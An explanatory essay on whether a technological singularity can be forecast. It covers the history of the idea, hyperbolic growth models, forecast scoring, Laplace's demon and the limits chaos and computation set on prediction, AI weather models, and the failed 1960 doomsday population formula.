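# Can a Technological Singularity Be Predicted? Determinism, Sudden Change and the Record of Forecasting

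## What a technological singularity is and what predicting one would mean

A technological singularity is a supposed point in history at which technical progress becomes so fast that past patterns no longer help people predict what comes next. Most writers who take the idea seriously expect artificial intelligence to bring it about. They reason that once machines can do the work of the people who design them, the speed of human thought will no longer limit progress. People who agree on whether a singularity will happen often disagree on whether anyone could know about it beforehand.

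Some technology executives now say that the singularity has already begun. In July 2026 Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, said "We are now, like, in the singularity", as Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke more cautiously of its foothills. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had started. They were not all talking about the same thing, and the history of the word explains why.

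### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The term "singularity" comes from *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, the Hungarian-American mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed, in his paraphrase, to be heading for "some essential singularity" after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The sentence does not mention thinking machines. The obituary also provides a little early evidence about foresight. Von Neumann correctly guessed most of the events leading up to the Second World War, but almost as soon as it ended he wrongly thought another calamity extremely likely.

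The British statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

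Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction novelist, gave the event its name. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, described the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as a point where "our old models must be discarded". He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and he thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind.

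The inventor Ray Kurzweil later brought the idea to a general audience, with a predicted date in the mid-2040s based on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the practice of estimating such dates from growth curves back to the historian Henry Adams. Adams started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and by 1909 was predicting that technical progress would be heading for infinity by 2025 at the latest.

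### A formula that reaches infinity

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the term. Of the three that matter most for prediction, Adams's is the mathematical one, in which a formula gives infinity at a finite date.

Take some quantity x, say the stock of technical knowledge, and let t be time. If x grows at a constant percentage rate, it obeys

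dx/dt = kx

where k is a constant. This is exponential growth. Each doubling takes the same time, about 0.69/k, and x never reaches infinity however long one waits. Now let the percentage rate itself rise in proportion to x:

dx/dt = kx²

This is hyperbolic growth. Starting from x₀ at time zero, the solution is x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t). The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(kx₀), the finite-time singularity, where the formula is undefined. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, just as 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on adds up to 20.

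The table shows two quantities that start at 1 and double in the first ten years (k is 0.069 for the exponential one and 0.05 for the hyperbolic one).

| Size reached | Exponential: length of this doubling | Exponential: year reached | Hyperbolic: length of this doubling | Hyperbolic: year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 years | 10 | 10 years | 10 |
| 4 | 10 years | 20 | 5 years | 15 |
| 8 | 10 years | 30 | 2.5 years | 17.5 |
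| 16 | 10 years | 40 | 1.25 years | 18.75 |
| 32 | 10 years | 50 | 0.625 years | 19.375 |

After twenty doublings, each quantity has grown about a millionfold. The exponential one reaches that size in year 200, while the hyperbolic one reaches it roughly ten minutes before the twenty-year mark. Early on, the two are hard to tell apart. At year 5 the exponential quantity is 1.41 and the hyperbolic one is 1.33, and errors in measuring something like "knowledge" could easily be larger than that difference.

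The economist Michael Kremer's model of world population, which Sandberg gives as a widely quoted example, explains how something could grow in proportion to its own square. In the model, technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people who might have ideas. Income per head stays at subsistence, so population rises as far as technology allows. The percentage growth rate of population is therefore proportional to population, which gives the second equation above.

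In the general form dx/dt = gx^φ, any exponent φ above 1, not just 2, leads to infinity at a finite date, but the date is extremely sensitive to φ. If x first doubles in ten years, it reaches infinity at year 20 when φ = 2 and at about year 1,450 when φ = 1.01. Few people, if any, expect a literal infinity. Sandberg quotes the physicists Johansen and Sornette, who treat the infinite point as an idealisation that marks an abrupt change of regime. On that reading, such a formula would forecast roughly when it will stop applying.

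### A loop of machines, and a limit to foresight

Good's intelligence explosion is a different idea, a feedback loop in which machines improve the design of machines, each round faster than the last. His argument contains no equation, and it has a gap, because a machine that could design a better one might make it only slightly better or take a long time to do so. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who expects such an explosion, took the missing condition from nuclear chain reactions, which is that each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. At an average of 0.9, one improvement leads to ten in total, including itself, and the process dies out. At 1.1, it keeps growing until something such as a physical limit stops it.

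There may also be more than one loop. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three, in which AI improves software, improves chip technology or speeds up chip production. Training a new model takes much less time than building a chip factory, so the software loop would probably close first.

The remaining meaning is a limit to foresight. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, described a singularity as a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know than what came before, but "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". According to Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell used the word in a related way in the nineteenth century. His "singular points" were like a watershed, where a deviation too small to notice determines which valley one descends into.

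A person can accept any one of these meanings and reject the other two. Kremer's population model goes to infinity but contains no thinking machines. Good's loop could stop at a physical limit without anything becoming infinite, and someone who had measured the gain from each round might forecast it quite well. A machine far cleverer than people would be hard to anticipate even if it were never improved and growth stayed ordinary.

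Some claims about the singularity contradict each other. Yudkowsky pointed out that people can't consistently use Moore's law (the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip) to predict what 2099 will look like, after superhuman AI has arrived, if they also claim that nobody can predict what follows such minds. Their prediction also conflicts with the idea of an intelligence explosion, which would make progress faster than Moore's law predicts.

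Statements made in 2026 mix these meanings. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) means that AI is speeding up science as a whole so much that people find it hard to keep up, which is a looser meaning than any in Good. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy objected that "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity". TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) reports his objection alongside the views of two South African experts, who agreed that the test was AI that improves itself but disagreed about whether AI had passed it.

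### What a forecast could be about

Even once the term is defined, a forecaster may try to answer any of four questions: whether a break comes, when it comes, how sudden it is, and what follows. Good answered the first two. Vinge addressed all four, with very uneven confidence. He wrote that if a singularity is possible, it will happen, because each advance brings too great a competitive advantage for anyone to hold back. For the date, he gave a range of twenty-five years, of which four remain. He expected the break to be faster than any earlier technical revolution, but had "only analogies to point to" for the world a month or two afterwards.

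In his 2005 talk, Vinge distinguished soft and hard takeoffs by how suddenly they happen. A soft takeoff takes years, and people may argue about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors. A hard takeoff leaves no time to correct a bad forecast, while a soft one gives people something to watch, though no one can date it exactly because it doesn't happen at a single moment.

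A prediction of a singularity also needs to specify which quantity will depart from its trend. AI capability, the speed of research and economic output can grow at different rates, and different measures of any one of them can disagree. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration on several measures of capability, apparently starting with the release in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* examined AI's use in real work inside OpenAI and found that the length of tasks AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolated benchmark trends implied.

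The best evidence on the speed of research comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI, with human researchers still in control. The early stages of an intelligence explosion might look like this, but so might a one-time shift to a faster, steady rate. Only further increases in the rate would distinguish the two.

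The neuroscientist Anil Seth points out in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that from anywhere on an exponential curve, the way ahead looks impossibly steep and the way behind looks flat. Feeling that we are at the turning point is therefore no evidence that we are. A hyperbolic curve does have a special date, and doubling times that keep getting shorter are the sign of such a curve.

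Economic output would probably be the last of the three to depart from its past trend. An economy that grows at 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years, and much of its output depends on factories, power stations and other things that take years to build. A forecaster could correctly predict that AI research will depart from its trend within a decade but that economic output will not.

### What makes a forecast testable

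Predicting something means working out what is coming from the available data and computing power, early enough for the answer to be useful. This is a much more limited ability than that of Laplace's demon, an imagined intellect that knows the entire present state of the world and calculates its past and future.

A forecast is testable only if people who disagree beforehand would agree afterwards on whether it came true. "The singularity will arrive by 2045" is not testable, because informed people disagree about whether it arrived in 2026. "World economic output will double within some four-year period before 2045" is testable once the forecaster names the statistics that will be used to judge it. The forecast also needs a probability, because "might" and "could well" are compatible with any outcome.

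With enough such forecasts, one can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent of them happen. But it is easy to be well calibrated without making useful forecasts. If it rains on three days in ten, someone who announces a 30 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

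The Brier score also rewards telling the wet days from the dry ones. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the forecasts. Lower is better, and answering 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. Some authors add the squares for both outcomes, which doubles every score. Forecasters minimize their expected score by stating the probability they believe.

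Suppose, for example, that by "more probable than not" Good meant 60 percent. Nobody built an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, so his forecast scores (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, somewhat worse than the 0.25 that a 50 percent forecast would have scored. Had someone built one, his score would have been (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. A single score proves little, since a well-calibrated person is wrong on four in ten of the forecasts they make at 60 percent. A singularity would presumably happen only once, so nobody can build up a record of predicting them. Forecasters can be tested repeatedly on nearer questions, such as next year's benchmark results, but it is far from obvious that skill at those carries over to events decades away.

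Opinion on whether a singularity is predictable falls roughly into four camps. Kurzweil and his followers hold that past growth has been regular enough to predict the date by extrapolating it. A second camp argues that nobody can foresee knowledge that nobody yet has or, in Vinge's version, what minds greater than ours would do. A third, more cautious camp gives probabilities but no date. The fourth expects no sharp break. It includes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who doubts in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that our descendants will ever single out one "magic moment". Fisher and Severini, who divide the participants into believers and sceptics, argue that the two sides disagree less about AI than about how technology changes over time, a subject on which there is a historical record.

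## Laplace's demon: why a determined future may still be unpredictable

Determinism is the thesis that the present state of the world and the laws of nature fix everything that follows. If it is true, it is already settled whether a technological singularity will happen and, if so, on what day. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who gave the best-known statement of determinism, did not conclude from it that a clever enough human forecaster could work out the answer.

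### Laplace's passage and its place in his book

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), Laplace describes the present state of the universe as the effect of its earlier state and the cause of the next one. He then imagines an intelligence that knows, at one instant, all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it, and that can analyse these data. A single formula would give it the movements of the largest bodies and of the lightest atom. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain" (1902 English translation), and the future would be as plain as the past. Later writers called it Laplace's demon.

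Laplace derived his determinism from the principle of sufficient reason, that nothing happens without a cause, rather than from mechanics. He applied the principle to human choices as well as to planets.

Laplace used astronomy to show how close people can come to the imagined intelligence. Edmond Halley had realised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same comet, and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how much Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and put its closest approach to the sun near the beginning of April 1759. Laplace counts this as a success, although the closest approach came in mid-March. But he says astronomy gives only "a feeble idea" of the imagined intelligence, from which the human mind will always remain "infinitely removed". He holds that a molecule of air follows a path as certain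 as a planet's, and that the only difference is that people don't know enough to calculate it.

Laplace opens a book about probability with a determinist argument because he thinks probability depends partly on what people know and partly on what they don't. He illustrates this with three urns, one full of black balls and two full of white ones. Someone who doesn't know which is which should give a ball from urn C a one in three chance of being black. If they learn that urn A is white, the chance rises to one in two, and if they learn that B is white too, they can be certain. Only their knowledge has changed, since the ball's colour was fixed from the start. Similarly, a forecaster can give a singularity a 30 percent chance by some date and still believe that everything is determined. Laplace's rule for estimating the chance of an event from how often it has happened before is part of the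 same approach to probability.

To predict the future as Laplace describes, the demon needs exact data, the true laws of nature and enough computing power. It must also be outside the system it is predicting, a requirement Laplace doesn't mention. Determinism doesn't guarantee that anyone meets any of these requirements.

### Exact data

The threat to data is chaos. In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting states move apart exponentially, so that a starting error δ grows after a time t to δe^(λt), where λ is the rate at which errors grow. Let Δ be the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. The forecast stops being useful when δe^(λt) = Δ, which gives the prediction horizon:

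t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Better data extends a forecast only slightly, because the forecast's range grows with the logarithm of the initial precision. If errors double every two days, for example, λ is ln 2 divided by 2, or about 0.35 per day.

| Starting error, as a share of the tolerable error | Prediction horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33 days |
| 1 in 100 million | 53 days |

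Each thousandfold improvement in measurement accuracy extends the forecast horizon by about twenty days, because an error takes about ten doublings to grow a thousandfold. Slowing the error growth helps far more, since halving its rate, λ, doubles the whole horizon.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) tests this on a one-line equation, in which each value is the square of the last minus 1.9. If the first value is 0.5, the next is −1.65, and the values then jump about without ever repeating. Treat each value as a position in metres and each step as a second. If someone measures the starting position wrongly by one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), their prediction is off by more than 50 percent after 49 seconds. A measurement a million times finer only extends this to 74 seconds. Measuring down to the Planck length, often taken as the smallest physically meaningful length,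 would allow forecasts only about three times as far ahead as measuring to an ångström. But a crude measurement is enough to predict that the value will stay between −2 and 2.

The equation is deterministic, so a demon that knew the starting value exactly could predict every later value. Chaos therefore doesn't refute Laplace, but it means that a determined future can be unpredictable far ahead for anyone whose measurements have limited precision, including any machine that people could build.

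### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

This formula sets no upper limit on the forecast horizon. A forecaster can in principle gain another twenty days by measuring a thousand times more accurately. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere is harder to predict than this, because errors about small things, such as single clouds, grow much faster than errors about large ones and spread to larger scales. Each improvement in detail therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before.

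Suppose that knowing the largest weather systems allows eight days of forecasting, and that resolving features half as big adds four more. These figures are invented. Each further halving adds half as many days as the one before it, so the next adds two days, the one after that adds one, and so on. The total never reaches sixteen days, however fine the measurements. The steps shrink as the doubling times of hyperbolic growth do. If Lorenz was right, weather forecasts have a finite limit like this one as long as there is any error in the measurements. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "real" butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary chaos.

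*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. Lorenz's 1969 model left out processes that drive and damp real storms, and he later acknowledged that this made it a poor guide to the actual limit. Experiments with fuller models have put the limit at 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and above 20 days in the tropics.

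Vonich and Hakim tested the limit using GraphCast, a model that learned to forecast from decades of reconstructed past weather. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran the model forward, compared its forecast with the weather that followed, and worked backwards through the network to find a small change in the starting state that would have improved the forecast. They repeated this process many times. The adjusted starting states reduced the error at ten days by 86 percent on average. In 61 cases calculated at higher precision, the forecasts had practical skill for 27.5 days and some detectable skill for 33. The adjustments were no larger than the errors weather services typically make in estimating the state of the atmosphere.

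Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting state required knowing the outcome. The result is evidence that the model can follow the real weather for a month from some starting state, but weaker evidence that this was the true state of the atmosphere. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to a different model, Pangu-Weather, its error after four days fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast. Much of the adjustment had presumably made up for GraphCast's own faults.

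Their later work adds to this doubt. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and adjusted the model instead. This reduced the ten-day error by 76 percent, almost as much as the 79 percent from adjusting the starting state. A close fit to past weather therefore doesn't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong. They now say that their interpretation of the 30-day result is uncertain because the method may be overfitting, meaning that it can reproduce particular events without capturing their causes. The two-week limit now seems less likely to be a law of nature, but no one has yet exceeded it by a wide margin in a forecast made in advance.

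### True laws

On the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, the present state of the world fixes only the probabilities of what comes next, so the future is not determined. Other interpretations are deterministic, and physicists have not settled which is right. Random events among particles mostly average out in everyday objects, but a chaotic system can amplify them. If the usual interpretation is correct, even a demon with perfect knowledge of the present could give only probabilities for the weather in the distant future.

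A more practical problem is that a forecaster's model may be slightly wrong. If the equations are right and only the data are imperfect, the forecaster can run the model from many slightly different starting states and turn the spread of results into probabilities. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues argue in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* that this remedy fails when a nonlinear model differs even slightly from the system it describes. Every run then has the same fault, so the probabilities may be misleading. The philosopher Eric Winsberg and several co-authors have rejected the argument in at least four publications. Frigg and Smith reply in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022) that the criticisms fail.

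Weather services publish useful probabilities from imperfect models every day, which suggests that the danger is not universal. But they can check those probabilities against thousands of outcomes and correct them. Someone who dates a singularity from a growth equation has no outcomes to check against, and the date can be very sensitive to the equation. In the earlier example of a quantity that first doubles in ten years, raising the exponent φ from 1.01 to 1.02 makes the quantity become infinite after about 726 years instead of about 1,450, yet the two curves look the same for decades.

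### Enough computation

Even with exact data and true laws, a forecaster can't predict an event without finishing the calculation before it happens. For some systems, the forecaster can skip the intermediate steps. If a single planet circles a star, for example, a formula can be used to calculate its position in a thousand years without working through all the positions in between. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if no method reaches the result with much less work than following the system step by step. His examples include rows of black and white cells, where a simple rule sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours.

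The proven part of this goes back to Alan Turing in 1936. If a program could tell, for any computer program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever, then someone could write a second program that applies this checker to its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. It would run for ever if the prediction was that it would stop, and stop otherwise. The prediction would be wrong either way, so no such checker can exist. Matthew Cook later proved that one of Wolfram's rows of cells can imitate any computer program. No general method can therefore tell what that row will eventually do from every starting pattern, even though its rule is completely known and fits on one line.

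The proof assumes unlimited time and memory, and it rules out only a method that works in every case. Anyone can still find out what the cells will look like after a million steps by running the steps, and a faster machine will get there before a slower system does. Complexity theorists have also proved that some problems have no quick solution, but the claim that a particular natural or social process is irreducible is almost always a conjecture. An irreducible process may still have features that are easy to predict, such as its average. If the demon stands outside the universe and has unlimited computing power, it can go through every step.

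### A place outside the system

Unlimited computing power isn't enough for a forecaster inside the universe either. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves this without relying on the laws of physics, and *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) restates it more simply.

He starts with the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of nature allow. A forecasting device consists of two functions on this set. X gives the device's set-up in each history, including the question it is asked, and Y gives its answer, yes or no. The device can infer a fact about the world if, for every value the fact might have, some set-up makes the device correctly answer "Is this the value?" in every history that contains that set-up.

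For every device, there is something it can't infer. In a deterministic, classical universe, the argument runs as follows.

1. At ten o'clock someone asks a computer a yes-or-no question, which it must answer by eleven.
2. Take every state the universe could be in at eleven with "yes" on the computer's screen. Use the laws of nature to carry each of these states forward to noon, and call the resulting set H.
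3. The question is whether the universe will be outside H at noon.
4. If the screen shows "yes", the universe will be inside H, and the answer is wrong. If it shows "no", the universe will be outside H, and the answer is wrong again.

A bigger computer doesn't help, and neither does writing the correct answer into its program beforehand. Adding a second computer to supervise the first doesn't help either, because the two together count as one device, and there is a question that this device can't answer correctly. The argument doesn't depend on chaos or quantum mechanics.

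Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense". His proof applies to devices inside the universe, and Laplace never placed his intelligence there. The proof also rules out only guaranteed correctness, so a device that fails on one question may be right about almost everything else. The question it fails is built around its own answer, as if a weather service had to predict what its own screen will show, which no one needs it to do. Wolpert also proved that for any single fact there could be some device that infers it, and he notes that the impossibility often does not matter in practice.

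His other theorem is about two forecasters, each of whom can be set up in any way regardless of how the other is set up. Suppose Bob must predict whether Alice will answer yes, and Alice must predict whether Bob will answer no. They can't both be right, because Bob is right only if their answers match and Alice is right only if they differ. So in any group of independent forecasters, at most one can infer the conclusions of all the others. This seems to describe technology forecasting better than weather forecasting, because rival companies try to anticipate each other's plans, and a published forecast can lead people to act in ways that make it false.

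### From molecules to technology

Some totals and averages can be predicted even when the individual parts cannot, so these results alone do not show that technology is impossible to forecast. Nobody can follow one molecule in a bicycle tyre for long, but anyone can measure the pressure with a cheap gauge and use a simple law to calculate how it will change when the tyre warms up. Laplace gave a chapter to mortality tables, which can be used to predict how many people in a large population will die in a year without identifying who will.

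Such forecasts work because independent errors cancel out. If an insurer has a million customers and each has a 1 percent chance of dying this year, it should expect 10,000 deaths, give or take about 100. But the errors cancel only if the customers' deaths are nearly independent. If a shared risk, such as an epidemic, creates a correlation of just 0.0001 between any two customers, the typical error rises from 100 to about 1,000, and adding more customers hardly reduces it as a percentage of expected deaths.

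Weather research gives a more surprising example of the same advantage. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained neural networks on a simplified model atmosphere with 8 slow, large-scale variables and 256 fast, small-scale ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables about seven times more accurately than networks given the full data. The extra detail was accurate and relevant, but it also introduced fast-growing errors.

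The lives of individual inventors can therefore be chaotic and the total output of inventions still be predictable. But determinism is no reason to expect that total to follow a smooth curve. A brick column under a slowly increasing load obeys fixed laws, yet it shortens by a tiny, regular amount with each addition and then buckles. Someone who extrapolated the early measurements would miss the collapse. To extend a trend, a forecaster needs evidence that whatever produced it will continue.

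A single discovery can move the aggregate only if it is large compared with everything else going on, or if it affects many other lines of work at once, as an epidemic affects many of an insurer's policyholders. Even then, if another team would have made the same discovery a year later, the first team's luck may change little beyond that year.

How much an accident changes a forecast depends on the form of growth. Suppose some measure of technology grows by 40 percent a year, and a lucky discovery doubles it overnight. If growth then continues at 40 percent, every later milestone arrives about two years early, whether it was five years away or fifty. Under hyperbolic growth, where the percentage rate rises in proportion to size, the same doubling halves the time left until the formula reaches infinity, so a date that was twenty years off is now ten years off. Accidents can therefore shift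 a forecast more under hyperbolic growth, which is the kind that believers in a finite-time singularity have in mind.

Single events that nobody could foresee matter even more at the start of an intelligence explosion, if it resembles Yudkowsky's chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers further ones. If each improvement triggers 1.1 others on average, with the number varying at random according to a Poisson distribution, a chain that begins with one improvement still dies out about 82 percent of the time. The timing of the explosion would then depend on such events. With a hundred such chains running at once, however, at least one almost certainly survives. An explosion might thus be easier to forecast if it began in a large research field than if it began with a single program in a single laboratory.

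### Would a superintelligence come closer to the demon?

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* argues that machines with enormous computing power might be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning. If a millionfold improvement in measurement extends a forecast from 49 seconds to 74, then exponential growth in knowledge produces only linear growth in how far ahead we can predict. The paper also reports an experiment in which Stockfish, a chess program, looked for the best move in 100 positions while examining more and more continuations. After about half a million continuations, each doubling of the search changed its choice only about 5 percent of the time.

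The point about chaos is sound, but the conclusion is too strong. The chess experiment compared Stockfish with a deeper search by Stockfish, so it couldn't detect a better way of judging positions. Yet the paper reports that AlphaZero, a program based on neural networks, decisively beat Stockfish in a match of 1,000 games. A small advantage in foresight can also give a large advantage over a rival. According to the same paper, a player who finds a better move just 5 percent of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70 percent of games.

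More importantly, the paper considers only one way of extending the horizon, reducing the starting error. AI weather models provide another. After training on about forty years of data, they now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures of accuracy, using a tiny fraction of the computing power. One earlier estimate had put the data needed for this kind of forecasting at 10³⁰ years. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute much of this success to what the training data leave out, explaining that the models learn the average effect of small, fast processes on large-scale weather without taking on their rapid error growth. In the horizon formula, this means a smaller λ. In the simplified atmosphere, λ was about eight times smaller, which would make the horizon eight times longer. By comparison, if errors double every two days, making the starting error eight times smaller adds only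 six days to the horizon.

A superintelligence might be good at finding such summaries for economies and technologies as well as for weather. But AI weather models are poor at predicting extremes that have no precedent in their training data, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether the missing detail is part of the reason. A singularity would also be an extreme event without precedent.

A superintelligence would also be limited by being part of the world it was trying to predict. To forecast technology, it would have to forecast its own discoveries, and Karl Popper argued that nobody can know today what they will discover only tomorrow. If it had rivals of similar ability, Wolpert's theorem about Alice and Bob would apply to them. The more of the world's research it carried out, the more the future of technology would depend on its own decisions. It might then know roughly when a break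 was coming because it intended to cause one, but outsiders trying to predict the date would not have that knowledge.

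## The view that the date can be read from growth curves

People who date the singularity from growth curves claim that the sum of inventions grows regularly enough to extrapolate, even if particular inventions can't be foreseen, much as an insurer can forecast the number of deaths without knowing who will die. Their best evidence is how little the great shocks of history disturb the long-run totals. Kurzweil's chart of the computing power that a dollar buys runs from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits, and it shows no obvious dip during the Depression or the Second World War. A plausible reason is that when one laboratory misses a discovery, a rival often makes it soon afterwards, and a war that stops some research increases funding for other research.

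### Henry Adams's two dates

Henry Adams started from coal output and later extended his law of acceleration to thought. According to Fisher and Severini, he believed that thought progresses as regularly as anything in mechanics. In his 1909 essay *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, Adams divided history into phases and supposed that each lasts the square root of the previous phase's length in years. A religious phase of 90,000 years gave way to a mechanical phase of 300, from 1600 to 1900. An electrical phase of about 17 years would follow, then a final one of about 4, and thought would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the limit would come in 2025.

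So moving the line Adams drew between two phases by a century moves the more famous of his dates by a century. The rule also depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the rule gives 60 months, or five years, instead of seventeen. If Adams had counted in months, his first date would have been about 1905, before he wrote the essay.

### The doomsday formula of 1960

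Population provides a much better test, because the forecasters published an equation and the date has now passed. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They calculated that the world's population would reach infinity on that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

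Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their growth rate falls as their numbers rise, and the population levels off. The paper argued that people are different because they communicate. They can form coalitions against hunger and other natural hazards, and a larger coalition may do better than a small one. The authors therefore let the growth rate rise with the population, N:

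dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

The solution is N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where t₀ is the date of infinity and a₀, K and k are constants. They fitted this curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Because k is so close to 1, growth is almost exactly hyperbolic, and each doubling takes about half the remaining time. The historical estimates typically lay within about 7 percent of the curve, and the predicted date had a stated margin of 5.5 years either way.

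They also calculated how closely earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the evidence available at the time. Charlemagne could have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. An estimate that settles as data accumulate is a good sign for a forecasting method, but the researchers had chosen the form of the curve after seeing all the data.

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates of the actual population, in billions.

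| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

For thirty years, the formula predicted too few people. In an October 2026 essay in *Science*, quoted by Nautilus, the economist Javier Birchenall writes that conventional projections repeatedly underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s and that the formula consistently beat them. Demographers had not expected this. In 1962 Harold Dorn wrote that the forecast would set a record for how quickly it proved unreliable, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). A quarter of a century later, Umpleby, who has collected the follow-ups to the paper, published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

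Population began to fall behind the formula's projection in about 1993 (SciTechDaily, 2026). Researchers held a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna on 13 November 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong*, 2026).

The growth rate fell below the formula's prediction much earlier than the total did. The population grew by about 2 percent a year between 1960 and 1974, when the formula predicted 1.7 percent, and by about 1.7 percent a year between 1974 and 1987, when it predicted 2.2. By the time growth dropped below the predicted rate in the 1970s, the population was so far above the curve that the curve did not catch up until the 1990s, which shows that a trend can keep fitting the data for decades after its cause has weakened.

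### What went wrong, and whether it was a joke

The growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, just after the paper came out. "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says of von Foerster in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

Birchenall finds no error in the mathematics, but he thinks von Foerster mistook the demographic conditions of one period for a permanent law. He points out that someone in 200 BCE who extended the trends of the Neolithic, when farming spread, would have expected today's population by the year 1000. He shows that the same mistake can also predict extinction, by supposing that Japan's current rate of natural decrease spreads to the whole world and continues until nobody is left. In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch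 nicht untergeht*, he is similarly cautious about AI, arguing that its present rate of progress may be real and important without putting the world on an inevitable course towards endlessly accelerating growth.

The demographer Dalkhat Ediev, who spoke to the Austrian news agency APA, is less critical of the formula. He thinks its close fit from 1600 to the mid-twentieth century may reflect a real feedback between population and knowledge, of the kind that Kremer modelled. But he also thinks it could never have worked as a forecast, because there is a biological limit to how many children a woman can have. (For the middle of 2025, the formula gives a population of about 130 billion, doubling in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes.) Most of the acceleration came from falling death rates, especially among children, and once nearly all children survive, that source of growth is used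 up.

Whether the failure of 1960 counts against forecasts about AI depends largely on that feedback. Population growth slowed because people began to have fewer children as they grew richer, so extra output no longer produced extra minds. If machines could do research, extra output could again produce more researchers, and the feedback might resume. Someone who predicts a date for the singularity can therefore accept everything Birchenall says about population, but still has to show that the new feedback exists and is strong enough. A curve fitted to the old feedback can't show that.

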